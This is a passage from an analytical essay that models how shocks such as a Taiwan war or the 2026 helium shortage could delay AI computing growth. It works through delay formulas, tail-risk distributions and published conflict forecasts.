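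This is a clear improvement, but it leaves some doubt about shocks to AI inputs. Its example of an excluded slowdown is government intervention. If a war destroyed chip plants, companies might still progress as fast as was technically feasible with their remaining chips, so a reader could take the condition either to exclude such a war or to include it.

The forecasters' other adjustments do not separately account for a sudden shock. Halstead lowered the model's probability that an "automated coder" would arrive by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly because of unknown unknowns. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The reduction reflects a general suspicion that the model is too confident and includes no specific estimate for wars or supply failures. One of the model's authors explained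 in a reply to a reader that the model also lets the growth of computing power slow in later years of the forecast, but this slowdown is gradual and does not represent a sudden loss of computing power.

An unconditional forecast also requires the chance of a large shock before the date in question and the chance of reaching the milestone despite one. If these were 15% and 30%, Halstead's 60% would become 0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 30% = 55.5%. The change is modest because a shock is unlikely in so short a time. For a later date, a shock would be more likely and the correction could be larger.

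The LessWrong forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says that forecasters rarely deal with this. It accepts that a model can reasonably leave out shocks from outside AI, but argues that forecasters should state the omission clearly and, if the risk is substantial, estimate it. It cites the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts as an example that does not mention a possible conflict. The August update at least partly meets the request for a clear condition, but deliberately gives no probability that the condition will fail.

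The model's latest version simulates the leading AI company's training runs, partly so that the forecasters can estimate the effect of policies that reduce the available computing power. A forecaster could use the same simulation to study a loss of chips, but someone else would have to supply the loss's probability and size.

### Substitutes for the missing data

Barro's method of pooling history has the advantage of using events that really happened. Its weakness is that those events may not be comparable to a shock to AI progress, since most of the countries in Barro's data had no industry as concentrated as advanced chip manufacturing is now. An analyst could instead pool disruptions to other concentrated industries, but would have to explain why those industries resemble chip manufacturing. Pooling works better for the causes of a shock, such as major wars, than for its effects on computing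 power.

Market prices can include information about an event before it happens, as the forward price of the peso did. But they combine the event's probability with its size, so a forward price of 7.85 cents fits a 5% chance of a 3-cent fall and a 10% chance of a 1.5-cent fall equally well. Options, which pay out only if a price passes a chosen level, can help separate the two. Ghosh and Julliard cite work by Backus, Chernov and Martin, who found that options on share indices imply much smaller disasters than those in the usual calibrations.

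Probabilities inferred from prices are also too high for events that people especially want to insure against. In the earlier example, a contract that paid one dollar in a disaster would cost about 1.7% × 3.9, or 6.6 cents, ignoring interest. Someone who took its price as a probability would estimate 6.6% instead of 1.7%. The estimate can instead be too low if buyers doubt that the seller could pay after a catastrophe.

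It is hard to find a market price that isolates the loss a shock would cause to AI progress. A chip maker's shares can fall because of a new competitor or weak demand, with no threat to the supply of chips. Prediction markets can cover a particular event, such as an invasion of Taiwan, but the effect on AI would depend on what happened to the chip plants and how quickly others replaced them. Markets are probably most useful for showing whether a risk has recently risen, because a stable bias would affect earlier and later prices alike.

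Experts can use information that is in neither historical records nor prices, such as how much spare equipment a factory holds. They can also split the problem into parts, estimating separately the chance of a war, the chance that it closes a plant, and the time needed to reopen the plant. Some of these parts have records even if the whole sequence has never happened. But nobody can check how well an expert predicts events that have not happened, and experts who agree may have read the same analyses. Treating ten such opinions as ten independent observations would repeat the mistake of counting one world war many times.

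A reasonable approach would therefore be to estimate the frequency of possible causes from pooled history, use market prices to check whether the present looks unusual, and ask experts mainly about the steps from cause to loss. The result should be reported for several priors, because estimates from these sources can easily differ by a factor of ten.

### Could a missing disaster explain anything?

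Mehra and Prescott's complaint applies to AI forecasts too. If a shock has never happened, a forecaster could choose its probability to defend almost any date for advanced AI. Even five years without the shock would not refute that choice.

The debate over the equity premium shows how to limit this freedom. Barro took his probability of disaster from national accounts, not from the share returns he wanted to explain. Ghosh and Julliard could then compare how often the theory needed disasters to occur with how often they occurred in the record. A theory that requires a disaster every 6 to 10 years is hard to defend if countries actually have one every 59 years. Researchers still disagree about whether the theory requires disasters that often, but evidence can address the objection.

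A forecaster can do something similar by stating what the assumed shock implies about smaller ones. Suppose someone claims that shocks causing at least 12 months of delay occur at a rate of 5% a year, and that delays follow a power law with α = 2 from one month up. Shocks of at least one month must then occur 12 times as often, or 0.6 times a year. The claim therefore implies an average of nine in 15 years, with about a 0.01% chance of none. If careful research found no delay of even a month in that period, the claim would be very hard to defend, even though it implies an average of fewer than one 12-month shock over the same 15 years.

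This test fails if the danger comes from a war with its own causes. Someone who believes the danger comes from such a war has to defend the war's probability with evidence about wars, such as how often similar rivalries have led to one. If they can't, they should present the probability as only a prior.

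## From the size of an event to computing power lost

How many AI chips go unmade after a shock depends on where it strikes, how much of the missing input buyers have in stock, whether other suppliers can replace it and how long repairs take. An earthquake's magnitude, a war's death toll and a depression's fall in GDP are therefore poor guides to the number of chips lost. The strikes on Ras Laffan in February 2026 hit one industrial complex, yet they helped take about 30% of the world's helium off the market. A far deadlier war in a country that sells nothing to chip makers might not reduce the supply of AI chips.

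A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much chip production an event would stop, and for how long, before calculating how far this would set back the stock of AI computing power. The calculation is easy once we choose some assumptions, but there is little evidence on how much production would be lost.

### How a cheap input can stop expensive production

The world market for integrated circuits is worth about $500 billion a year. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) estimates that a 5% cut in supply would cost about $25 billion in the long run and about $250 billion in the short run.

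The long-run figure comes from Hulten's theorem. For a small change in how productively an industry makes a good, the percentage change in GDP is

% change in GDP = % change in productivity × (spending on the good / GDP).

If productivity falls by 5%, circuits become about 5% more expensive, and buyers spend roughly $25 billion more (5% of $500 billion) to get the same amount as before. This assumes that buyers can find new suppliers, workers can change jobs and prices can adjust.

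In the short run, Elliott and Jackson hold all of these fixed. A car maker that lacks one cheap chip can't finish the car, even by hiring more workers. A 5% shortage of circuits therefore cuts production of the goods that contain them by 5%. Those goods are worth about $5 trillion in total, so the loss is $250 billion. The economist Larry Summers made a similar point about electricity, which he put at only 4% of the economy. Losing 80% of it would reduce output by far more than 3%.

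Elliott and Jackson treat the $250 billion as an upper bound. The loss reaches that bound if, for example, the shock hits every producer of an input and all the firms that make a given product need that input. The loss is usually smaller if some firms have a second supplier or use a different production method. In the medium run, workers stay where they are but prices can change, so the scarce input goes to the buyers who value it most.

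The Japanese earthquake of 2011 is consistent with this. Elliott and Jackson cite Carvalho and colleagues, who estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points, of which the affected region accounted for less than 0.1 points. The rest spread through customers and suppliers. Carvalho and colleagues also found that firms could partly replace missing inputs within a year, whereas Barrot and Sauvagnat, whom Elliott and Jackson also cite, found that firms could hardly do so within a quarter.

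The same reasoning applies to estimating the loss of AI chips. If every AI chip requires a certain material, a 10% shortage of it could at first stop up to 10% of AI chip production, however little the material costs. The loss should then shrink as prices rise. AI chips sell for tens of thousands of dollars each, so their makers can usually outbid other buyers of helium or factory time. Makers of phones and cars may therefore bear most of a shortage of any input they share with AI chipmakers.

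### How long stocks last

A plant can avoid losing any production if replacement supplies arrive before its stocks run out. If it holds enough of an input for s months of normal use and loses a share m of its deliveries, the stock fills the gap for s/m months. With two months' stock, a plant can run normally for 6.7 months after losing 30% of its deliveries, or for 2.3 months after losing 88%.

The buyer's dependence on the lost supplier therefore matters more at first than the supplier's share of the world market. Switching suppliers may also take time, because the buyer may have to test the new material and the new supplier may need special equipment to deliver it. If the switch takes four months, the first plant loses nothing, while the second loses most of its production for about seven weeks.

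### From lost chips to months of delay

Let C₀ be the stock of AI computing power when a shock begins, and suppose it would otherwise have grown at a constant rate g. After t years it would have been

C(t) = C₀ e^(gt).

If the stock triples every year, g = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Ignoring chips that wear out, the new supply over T years equals the growth in the stock, which is C₀(e^(gT) − 1). If the shock removes a share d of this supply, the stock after T years is

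C₀[1 + (1 − d)(e^(gT) − 1)].

Without the shock, the stock would have reached this size earlier, at a time s that satisfies e^(gs) = 1 + (1 − d)(e^(gT) − 1). The delay is the gap between T and s:

delay = T − ln[1 + (1 − d)(e^(gT) − 1)]/g.

For example, if the world loses half of a year's new supply, the stock doubles that year instead of tripling. It would normally have doubled in ln 2/ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years, so it ends the year 0.37 years, or 4.4 months, behind. The table gives the delay in months for other losses, assuming the stock normally triples each year.

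| Share of new supply lost | For 3 months | For 1 year | For 2 years | For 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 18 | 25 |
| 100% | 3 | 12 | 24 | 60 |

A total halt causes a delay equal to its length, whatever the growth rate. For a partial loss, the delay cannot exceed −ln(1 − d)/g, which is 7.6 months if d is 50%. The delay from a partial shortage therefore need not have a heavy tail, even if the duration of shortages does.

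This limit exists only because the formula assumes that the surviving supply keeps growing as fast as before. If half the supply instead disappears for five years and the other half stays at its pre-shock level, the delay is 46 months rather than 7.5. The delay here depends much more on whether the surviving plants can expand than on the exact share lost.

The formula also gives the delay only at the end of the shock. The delay is permanent if new supply then resumes in proportion to the smaller stock. If new supply instead returns to its old schedule, the shortfall is a fixed amount of computing power, which matters less as the stock grows. In that case, the delay from losing half a year's supply would shrink from 4.4 months to 1.3 months after one year and 0.4 months after two. A one-year total halt would leave a delay of 2.7 months after one year of normal supply. This recovery requires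 companies to have kept building new plants during the shock, but it doesn't require extra production afterward.

### Is threefold growth the right assumption?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI inputs, measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform as many operations per second. It had earlier estimated growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022.

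The latest figures suggest that threefold annual growth is now slightly too high. Epoch AI found that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put annual growth in total computing capacity at 2.6 times. The two figures are comparable because quarterly additions and total capacity grow at the same rate under steady exponential growth.

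For a shock that lasts a year, the growth rate of the stock of computing power makes little difference. Losing half the new supply sets the stock back 4.3 months if it grows 3.3-fold a year, and 4.7 months if it grows 2.5-fold. Losing 10% sets it back 0.7 and 0.8 months, respectively.

Ignoring wear is also reasonable for short shocks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says retirements probably have only a small effect on the cumulative stock, because most of the computing power is in recently sold chips. The assumption is less accurate in a long halt, when old chips fail and nobody can replace them, so the delay could be longer than the halt.

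Chips also take time to install. By the end of 2025, companies had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of these were running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. If production halted, chips already on their way to data centres would postpone the effect, but they would not normally reduce the total delay.

A shock may delay a leading laboratory less than it delays the industry as a whole. OpenAI, for example, used only about 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI computing power at the end of 2025. In a shortage, it could try to rent chips from companies that use them for less valuable work.

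### How long chip plants have stopped

On 3 April 2024, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck eastern Taiwan. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, told investors that more than 70% of its tools were working again within ten hours and all of them by the end of the third day. It scrapped some wafers, the silicon discs on which it makes chips, and estimated its losses at about NT$3 billion, less than 0.5% of that quarter's revenue.

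Smaller events have stopped plants for much longer. In February 2021, a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, which took about six weeks to return to normal. Samsung said the shutdown affected about 71,000 wafers. The following month, a fire in one building at Renesas's plant in Naka, Japan, stopped production there for about four weeks. Renesas needed about three months to regain its previous output.

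These stoppages came during the chip shortage of 2021 but were only part of its cause. Elliott and Jackson also list a drought in Taiwan, long waits for manufacturing equipment, and a surge in demand for electronics during the pandemic. Attributing all the lost production of cars and consoles to the stoppages would greatly exaggerate their effect.

None of the three would have caused a large delay in AI computing power, even if the plants had made only AI chips. A complete three-day halt in the world's AI chip production would cause a three-day delay. If a plant that supplied 10% of new AI computing power closed for three months, the delay would be about eight days. With a threshold of one month of delay, this record would contain no exceedances, so it can't help to estimate the tail.

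### The helium shortage of 2026

Ras Laffan was one of two plants in the world that could produce helium pure enough for chip making, according to Tom's Hardware. The strikes damaged the site, and the war also closed the Strait of Hormuz to most Western shipping from 28 February, so Qatar could not export normally even from undamaged equipment. The damage explains only the 14% cut in Qatar's annual exports. The far larger loss of world supply also reflects the blocked shipments, which could resume as soon as ships can pass.

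Prices soon rose by 40% to 100%. In an early report, Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*, helium consultant Phil Kornbluth warned that if the outage lasted more than about two weeks, gas distributors might have to move their cryogenic equipment and get new supply arrangements approved. He thought this could take months, even if Qatar resumed production in the meantime.

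The main chip-making countries relied heavily on Qatar for rare gases such as helium. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. South Korea bought 64.7% of its imported helium there. Taiwan's buyers had therefore become more vulnerable to a single event in the years before the war, although the world's helium supply may have looked no riskier.

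At a trade fair in Shanghai in late March, the China sales head of VAT, a Swiss maker of components for the chip industry, said tight helium supply was already affecting production at his company and others (Reuters' *Helium Shortage Has Started Impacting Tech Supply Chains, Execs Say* (2026)). A consultant at the fair said companies could do little immediately beyond slowing production and prioritizing critical products.

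The largest chip makers were more confident. In mid-April, TSMC's chief financial officer said that the company bought from several suppliers in different regions, held safety stocks and expected no near-term effect on its operations. Its first-quarter revenue was 35.1% higher than a year earlier, according to AFP's *TSMC says war not expected to impact material supply in 'near term'* (2026), but this is weak evidence because only the last month of the quarter came after the strikes. SK Hynix, a South Korean memory chip maker, said that it had enough stock and that there was "almost no chance" the shortage would affect it. Both companies had good reason to reassure investors, and neither said how many months its helium would last.

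Buyers then found other suppliers, although a temporary Chinese export ban made the search harder. By July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were each getting more of their helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026), which drew on customs data and other reporting. Later that month, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) warned about relying so heavily on a single country again.

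Other buffers are limited. The American government sold its helium reserve in 2024, so it could not release helium as it can release oil. Hospitals can have MRI scanners re-engineered to capture and recycle the gas, and chip plants can recover some of theirs, but installing the equipment takes time. Neon could replace helium for cooling, but a physicist told Marketplace that it might cost 10,000 times as much.

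The shortage had not ended by November. Polar Semiconductor, a chip maker in Minnesota, said one of its three helium suppliers was restricting deliveries. Marketplace interviewed a chemistry professor who had not heard of any company shutting a plant. This is weak evidence that none did, but a long closure at a major chip maker would have been hard to hide.

### How many AI chips did the shortage cost?

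Published figures show no loss of AI chips attributable to the helium shortage. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the second. The newer chips were also more powerful, so the computing power shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI.

That doesn't prove the loss was zero, because Broadcom might have shipped more with plentiful helium. Growth in quarterly additions slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but most of that slowdown came before the war. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, though it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

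The shortage may also have affected parts of the industry that were not limiting AI chip production. Epoch AI found in March 2026 that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory. If these were still the bottlenecks during the shortage, a small loss of processor production might not have reduced the number of finished AI chips, while a similar loss at a plant making high-bandwidth memory could have reduced it directly.

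The delay formula can show how much an undetected loss would matter. Suppose AI chip production from March to November was 5% lower than it would otherwise have been. If the stock was growing by a factor of 2.6 a year, the delay would be about ten days. Nobody could find a loss this small in the sales data, since Epoch AI's estimates for particular chips are often uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

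A forecaster who assumed that losing 30% of the world's helium would stop 30% of AI chip production would have predicted a delay of about two months over the same period. That would have been a reasonable short-run upper bound, but it leaves out helium stocks, new suppliers and chip makers' ability to outbid other users. A record of shocks should therefore list the shortage as a large loss of helium with a delay that was probably close to zero. Listing it as a 30% loss of AI chips would make the estimated tail too heavy.

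About 70% of the world's helium remained available, and the new suppliers sold essentially the same gas. Buyers of advanced chips would have far fewer alternatives if TSMC stopped production, so AI chip production may not survive every shortage.

### What a war over Taiwan could cost

Close to 90% of the most advanced chips come from Taiwan, according to figures that Elliott and Jackson cite. Published estimates of a war's effect on chip production differ enormously. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes one report's estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also quotes a much more pessimistic discussion, which predicted that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for "perhaps 15 years".

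The forum post takes both figures from other sources and does not explain how they were calculated. It describes its discussion of how a war would affect AI as mostly speculation. The two figures also measure different things. The first is the time rivals would need to match TSMC's technology, and they could do that in 20 months without matching its output. The second is the fall in production of all microprocessors, which is not the same as the fall in AI chips.

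Turning either figure into a delay requires assumptions about how much supply survives and whether it grows. The table shows the delay in four cases, with threefold growth before the war.

| Assumed loss of new AI chips | Surviving supply | Delay when the loss ends |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for 20 months | Keeps growing threefold a year | 15 months |
| 100% for 20 months | None | 20 months |
| 99% for 15 years | Keeps growing threefold a year | 4.2 years |
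| 99% for 15 years | Stays at its initial level | 14.9 years |

The last two cases start with the same loss, but their delays differ by more than ten years. The pessimistic prediction is closer to the last case, because it describes production that stays low. It assumes that plants outside Taiwan could not expand much in 15 years, despite the enormous profits from doing so. That might be true if the war also cut off the equipment and materials those plants need. Without such an explanation, 15 years is hard to defend as a central estimate.

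The 20-month figure could easily be too optimistic. The post argues that much of TSMC's advantage lies in its engineers and in knowledge that only a few people have, which a rival can't buy the way it can buy machines. Even if rivals caught up in 20 months, they might only restore TSMC's pre-war output, and without the war TSMC would have been producing several times as much by then. If so, the delay in the table's first case would rise from 15 months towards 20 after the loss had ended.

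The outcome also depends on whether the plants survive. The post predicts that a shooting war would destroy much of Taiwan's manufacturing, though TSMC's plant in Arizona and Intel's plants could keep operating and Chinese plants might escape attack. A blockade could stop almost as many chips from reaching buyers while leaving the plants intact. If a blockade stopped all new supply for a year and production then returned to its old schedule, the 12-month delay would shrink to less than three months within another year. If bombing destroyed the plants, companies would have to rebuild them and train people to run them before that recovery could begin.

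## A worked estimate of the delay from a rare shock

A war over Taiwan is only one way to lose a year of AI computing power. To estimate the chance of such a loss from any cause, a forecaster needs the frequency of shocks and the distribution of their severity. The delay over the next ten years then takes only a few lines to calculate, but almost none of the inputs come from measurement.

| Input | Value | Status | Basis |
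|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of AI computing power without a shock | 2.6 times a year | Measured | Epoch AI's estimates from chip sales |
| Shocks that each cost at least one month | 0.2 a year | Judged | Indirect evidence from past stoppages and crises |
| Timing of shocks | Poisson process with a constant rate | Assumed | A rough fit to the starts of wars |
| Threshold | 1 month of delay | Assumed | Chosen for convenience |
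| Scale, σ | 3 months | Assumed | Makes the typical shock cost three to four months |
| Shape parameter, ξ | 0, 0.5 or 1 | Assumed | Tails measured for other kinds of loss |

The growth rate matters only for converting lost supply into months of delay. At 2.6-fold annual growth, losing about an eighth of one year's new supply sets the stock back by one month. A partial loss could cause a 36-month delay only if it removed more than 94% of new supply or if the surviving plants could not keep expanding at the old pace.

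The three values of ξ correspond to different beliefs about which past losses resemble a loss of chips. If chip losses were distributed like the falls in consumption that Barro and Jin studied, delays would have an exponential tail, so ξ would be 0. The ξ for American blackouts is about 0.8, which is between the two higher values. The range excludes the ξ of 1.9 for war deaths because they are a poor guide to how long chip plants stay shut.

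### Is one shock every five years plausible?

At the assumed rate of 0.2 shocks a year, we should expect three in the 15-year record of AI computing power, and the chance of an empty record is only 5%. If careful research found no shocks, that would be evidence against the assumed rate. At a rate of 0.1, the chance of an empty record is 22%, so finding none would favour 0.1 over 0.2 by a factor of about 4.5. It would also nearly rule out a rate of 0.4.

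However, nobody has shown that the record contains no shocks. A one-month delay leaves the stock about 8% smaller than it would have been, and that gap is too small to see in Epoch AI's sales estimates. The chip shortage of 2021 is the obvious candidate for a shock that caused a one-month delay. To check, researchers would need to compare how many AI chips the plants had planned to make with how many they made. A single confirmed shock would be compatible with the assumed rate, which gives a 20% chance of seeing one or none.

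The history of possible causes also suggests that 0.2 may be too high. Barro's count of global economic shocks gives only 0.03 a year, so most of the assumed shocks would have to be smaller events such as fires, earthquakes and export bans. But neither the recent plant stoppages nor the helium shortage of 2026 seems to have delayed AI progress by as much as a month. However, a few plants now make most of the world's advanced chips, so the same accident could do more damage than ten years ago. A rate of 0.1 is at least as easy to defend as 0.2, while 0.4 would need new evidence.

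### The chance of a long delay

Under the generalised Pareto distribution, the share of shocks that cost more than x months is

(1 + ξ(x − 1)/3)^(−1/ξ),

or e^(−(x − 1)/3) when ξ = 0. For x = 12 and ξ = 0.5, this is (1 + 11/6)^−2, or about 12.5%. Two shocks a decade then give an expected 0.25 delays of more than 12 months, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−0.25, or about 22%. The table repeats the calculation for other delays and also halves and doubles the frequency. It counts a delay if the shock begins within the ten years, even if the full effect comes later.

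| Delay of more than | ξ | 0.1 shocks a year | 0.2 shocks a year | 0.4 shocks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 17% | 31% | 53% |
| 6 months | 0.5 | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| 6 months | 1 | 31% | 53% | 78% |
| 12 months | 0 | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 12 months | 0.5 | 12% | 22% | 39% |
| 12 months | 1 | 19% | 35% | 58% |
| 36 months | 0 | 0.0009% | 0.002% | 0.003% |
| 36 months | 0.5 | 2.1% | 4.2% | 8.2% |
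| 36 months | 1 | 7.6% | 15% | 27% |

For a six-month delay, the frequency matters more than the tail. With ξ at 0.5, going from the lowest frequency to the highest raises the chance from 26% to 70%, while raising ξ from 0 to 1 at the middle frequency raises it only from 31% to 53%. At 12 months, the tail matters more. At 36 months, the frequency changes the chance by a factor of about four, and ξ changes it by a factor of more than 8,000.

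Doubling the frequency of shocks can at most double the chance of a delay of any length. Changing ξ alters how fast that chance falls with each extra month, so its effect is larger for longer delays.

The assumed scale σ is as doubtful as the assumed frequency. With ξ = 0.5 and 0.2 shocks a year, halving σ from 3 months to 1.5 cuts the chance of a 12-month delay from 22% to 9%, and doubling it to 6 months raises the chance to 42%. Halving or doubling the frequency changes the chance less. Far into the tail, the chance grows as σ^(1/ξ), so at ξ = 0.5 doubling σ nearly quadruples it. Data on AI chips don't determine σ any more precisely than ξ.

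### Averaging over the tail

If a forecaster can't choose between the three values of ξ and treats them as equally likely, the chance of a very long delay is higher than under the middle value, ξ = 0.5. The chance of a delay of more than 12 months is the average of 5%, 22% and 35%, which is 21%, almost the same as the middle estimate. For a delay of more than 36 months, the average is 6.3%, one and a half times the middle estimate of 4.2%. For a delay of more than ten years, it is 1.8%, nearly four times the middle estimate of 0.5%.

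The middle value of ξ understates the risk of long delays because the risk rises faster as ξ increases. At 36 months, moving ξ from 0 to 0.5 adds about 4 percentage points to the risk, and moving it from 0.5 to 1 adds about 10, so the average risk is higher than the middle estimate. At 12 months the same steps add 17 and 13 points, so the average is slightly lower than the middle estimate. The average and the middle estimate are equal at a delay of about 17 months.

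Equal weights are an assumption too. Weights of 50% on ξ = 0, 40% on ξ = 0.5 and 10% on ξ = 1 would lower the chance of a delay of more than 36 months to 3.1%. Nearly half of that would still come from ξ = 1, the heaviest tail. For the longest delays, debating whether ξ = 1 should get a weight of 5% or 20% is more useful than improving the estimate at ξ = 0.5.

### Means, medians and ceilings

When ξ is below 1, the mean delay per shock is 1 + σ/(1 − ξ). This is 4 months at ξ = 0 and 7 months at ξ = 0.5, so the expected total delay over the decade is 8 months and 14 months respectively. At ξ = 1 the mean is infinite, and so is any average over values of ξ that gives ξ = 1 any weight, even 1%.

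The mean delay rises sharply well before ξ reaches 1. At ξ = 0.9 it is 31 months, more than four times the mean at ξ = 0.5, although the chance of a delay of more than a year rises only from 22% to 33%. Most of the increase in the mean comes from delays so long that nobody has any evidence about them.

At ξ = 1, the mean delay would be 12 months if delays were capped at ten years and 17 months if they were capped at 50, but nobody has good grounds for choosing either cap.

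The median delay hardly depends on ξ. Half of all shocks cause delays of more than 3.1 months at ξ = 0, 3.5 months at ξ = 0.5 and 4 months at ξ = 1. The median therefore describes a typical shock well but is almost useless for judging how bad a terrible one could be. The chance of exceeding a given delay is better for that purpose, because it is finite for every ξ and doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution far beyond that delay. Someone planning for a year without new chips needs the 12-month figure and doesn't have to decide whether a 40-year delay is possible.

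### Forecasts of a conflict over Taiwan

Forecasters have published many probabilities for a Chinese invasion or blockade of Taiwan, the most discussed cause of a long delay, and these provide a rough check on the calculation. Volunteers on the forecasting site Metaculus answer *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022) and *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023). Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* tracks the price on Polymarket, a market where people bet real money. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* quotes odds from Manifold, a similar market that uses play money. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* covers a much shorter period.

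| Forecast | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Orrery, July 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 13% |
| *Taiwan war timelines* | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 22% |
| *Taiwan war timelines* | Invasion before 2030 | 37% |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | Invasion by 2030 | 30% |
| Metaculus, July 2025 | Invasion by 2035 | 41% |
| Metaculus, June 2025 | Blockade before 2030 | 40% |
| Metaculus, June 2025 | Blockade before 2035 | 70% |
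| RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2025 | Invasion, blockade or attack on the main island within six months | 1% |

These numbers are hard to reconcile. If the risk were constant, a 1% chance every six months would add up to about 18% over ten years, far below 70%. The blockade forecast implies a risk of about 6% every six months until 2030. The risk may well rise later in the decade, but the blockade forecast also looks stale, because it showed the same percentages and the same 90 forecasters in November 2025 as in June.

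Forecasts for a fixed date can also change quickly. On the Metaculus invasion question, written by the user casens, forecasters put the chance of an invasion by 2028 at 20% in July 2025 and 10% in November. Their figure for an invasion by 2030 hardly moved over a longer period. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) reported that it was already 29% in May 2023. Because two years then passed without an invasion, the nearly unchanged total implies that forecasters raised their estimate of the yearly risk from about 5% to about 8%.

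The most recent reporting suggests the short-run risk is lower. According to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), American officials think an invasion before 2028 is increasingly unlikely. An anti-corruption campaign has delayed the Chinese military's preparations and left only two active members on a Central Military Commission that once had seven. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. The officials said the danger could increase from 2028 if the governing Democratic Progressive Party wins again. Liu (2026), in *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, argues that many observers overstate the likelihood of war.

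If the officials are right, the risk varies from year to year, and a forecaster should not extrapolate a low estimate for 2027 to the 2030s. A Poisson process with a fixed rate would assign the wrong risk to individual years, even if it gave the right total for the decade.

Expert surveys are less useful than they appear. TaiwanPlus' *70% of Global Security Experts Expect Chinese Attack on Taiwan by 2036* reports an Atlantic Council survey of nearly 450 people. It found that 70% of respondents expect an attempt to take Taiwan by force, which is different from a 70% probability of an attempt. If every respondent thought the chance was 55%, all of them might say they expected an attack. The share was 50% two years earlier and 65% one year earlier, when another 24% disagreed, according to the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035*. The rise may reflect many respondents moving their estimates from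 just below 50% to just above it.

Experts surveyed by the Council on Foreign Relations gave a crisis between China and Taiwan at least a 50% chance of happening in 2026, but they said the same of 28 of the survey's 30 scenarios. A crisis can also fall well short of a war. The survey may help rank dangers, but its percentages should not go into a calculation like this one.

Individual experts' predictions are also hard to score. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* collects several from 2021 and 2022. The American admiral Mike Gilday said that the window for an invasion could open as early as 2022 or 2023, and Taiwan's defence minister expected China to have the necessary capability by 2025. A year without an invasion refutes neither statement, because neither said that one would happen. The scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro did give a probability, a 100% chance of "some sort of use of force"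 within five years of 2022, but that phrase could cover events too small to affect any chip plant.

### From a conflict to a delay

A conflict over Taiwan would be a shock to AI progress only if it stopped enough chips for long enough. If we also assume that half of such conflicts would delay AI computing power by more than a year, the 18% from extending RAND's forecast becomes a 9% chance of such a delay over the decade. The 41% for an invasion becomes about 20%, and the 70% for a blockade becomes 35%. Half is probably too high for blockades, since some could end within weeks.

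The range for a Taiwan war, 9% to 35%, is nearly as wide as the 5% to 35% range for all shocks, so judgement about that one conflict does little to narrow the answer. But even 9% from Taiwan alone is more than the 5% that the thinnest tail (ξ = 0) gives for all causes together. Anyone who accepts the 9% figure has to choose a heavier tail, a larger σ or a higher frequency, or else treat a Taiwan war as a separate class of event.

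Treating a Taiwan war separately is probably most sensible, because it has its own causes. If ordinary shocks have an exponential tail and a Taiwan war independently brings a 20% chance of a delay of more than a year, the combined chance is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80, or 24%, close to the 22% from a single distribution with ξ = 0.5. The two approaches could give very different chances of a 36-month delay, because the separate estimate would depend on how long production took to recover after the war. Separate treatment also requires removing wars over Taiwan from the 0.2 shocks a year, so that they aren't counted twice.

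### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's derailment estimates

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are unusual among AI forecasters in giving explicit probabilities for wars, pandemics and depressions. Their essay was for a contest that asked about the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043, meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They multiplied ten probabilities and got 0.4%. The ten include one probability each that a war, a pandemic or a depression won't derail AI development or delay it past 2043.

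| Shock | How they reached the estimate | Chance of avoiding derailment |
|---|---|---|
| Wars | 40% chance of a severe war, and about 75% that it pushes AI past 2042 | 70% |
| Pandemics | 5% chance of derailment by a natural pandemic, and 5% by an engineered one | 90% |
| Depressions | 10% chance of a depression in 20 years, and half of them cause derailment | 95% |

All three estimates are judgements, though some of the steps draw on historical data. The depression estimate treats the Great Depression as the only depression in about 200 years to have slowed American technology. Patent applications fell by more than 40% at that time and did not return to their earlier peak until the 1960s. One event in 200 years is a rate of 0.5% a year, far below Barro's 3%, though his count includes the two world wars. For pandemics, the essay cites an estimated 18% chance that one on the scale of the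 1918 influenza will occur within 20 years, but its authors think that vaccines and other countermeasures would usually prevent a decisive delay.

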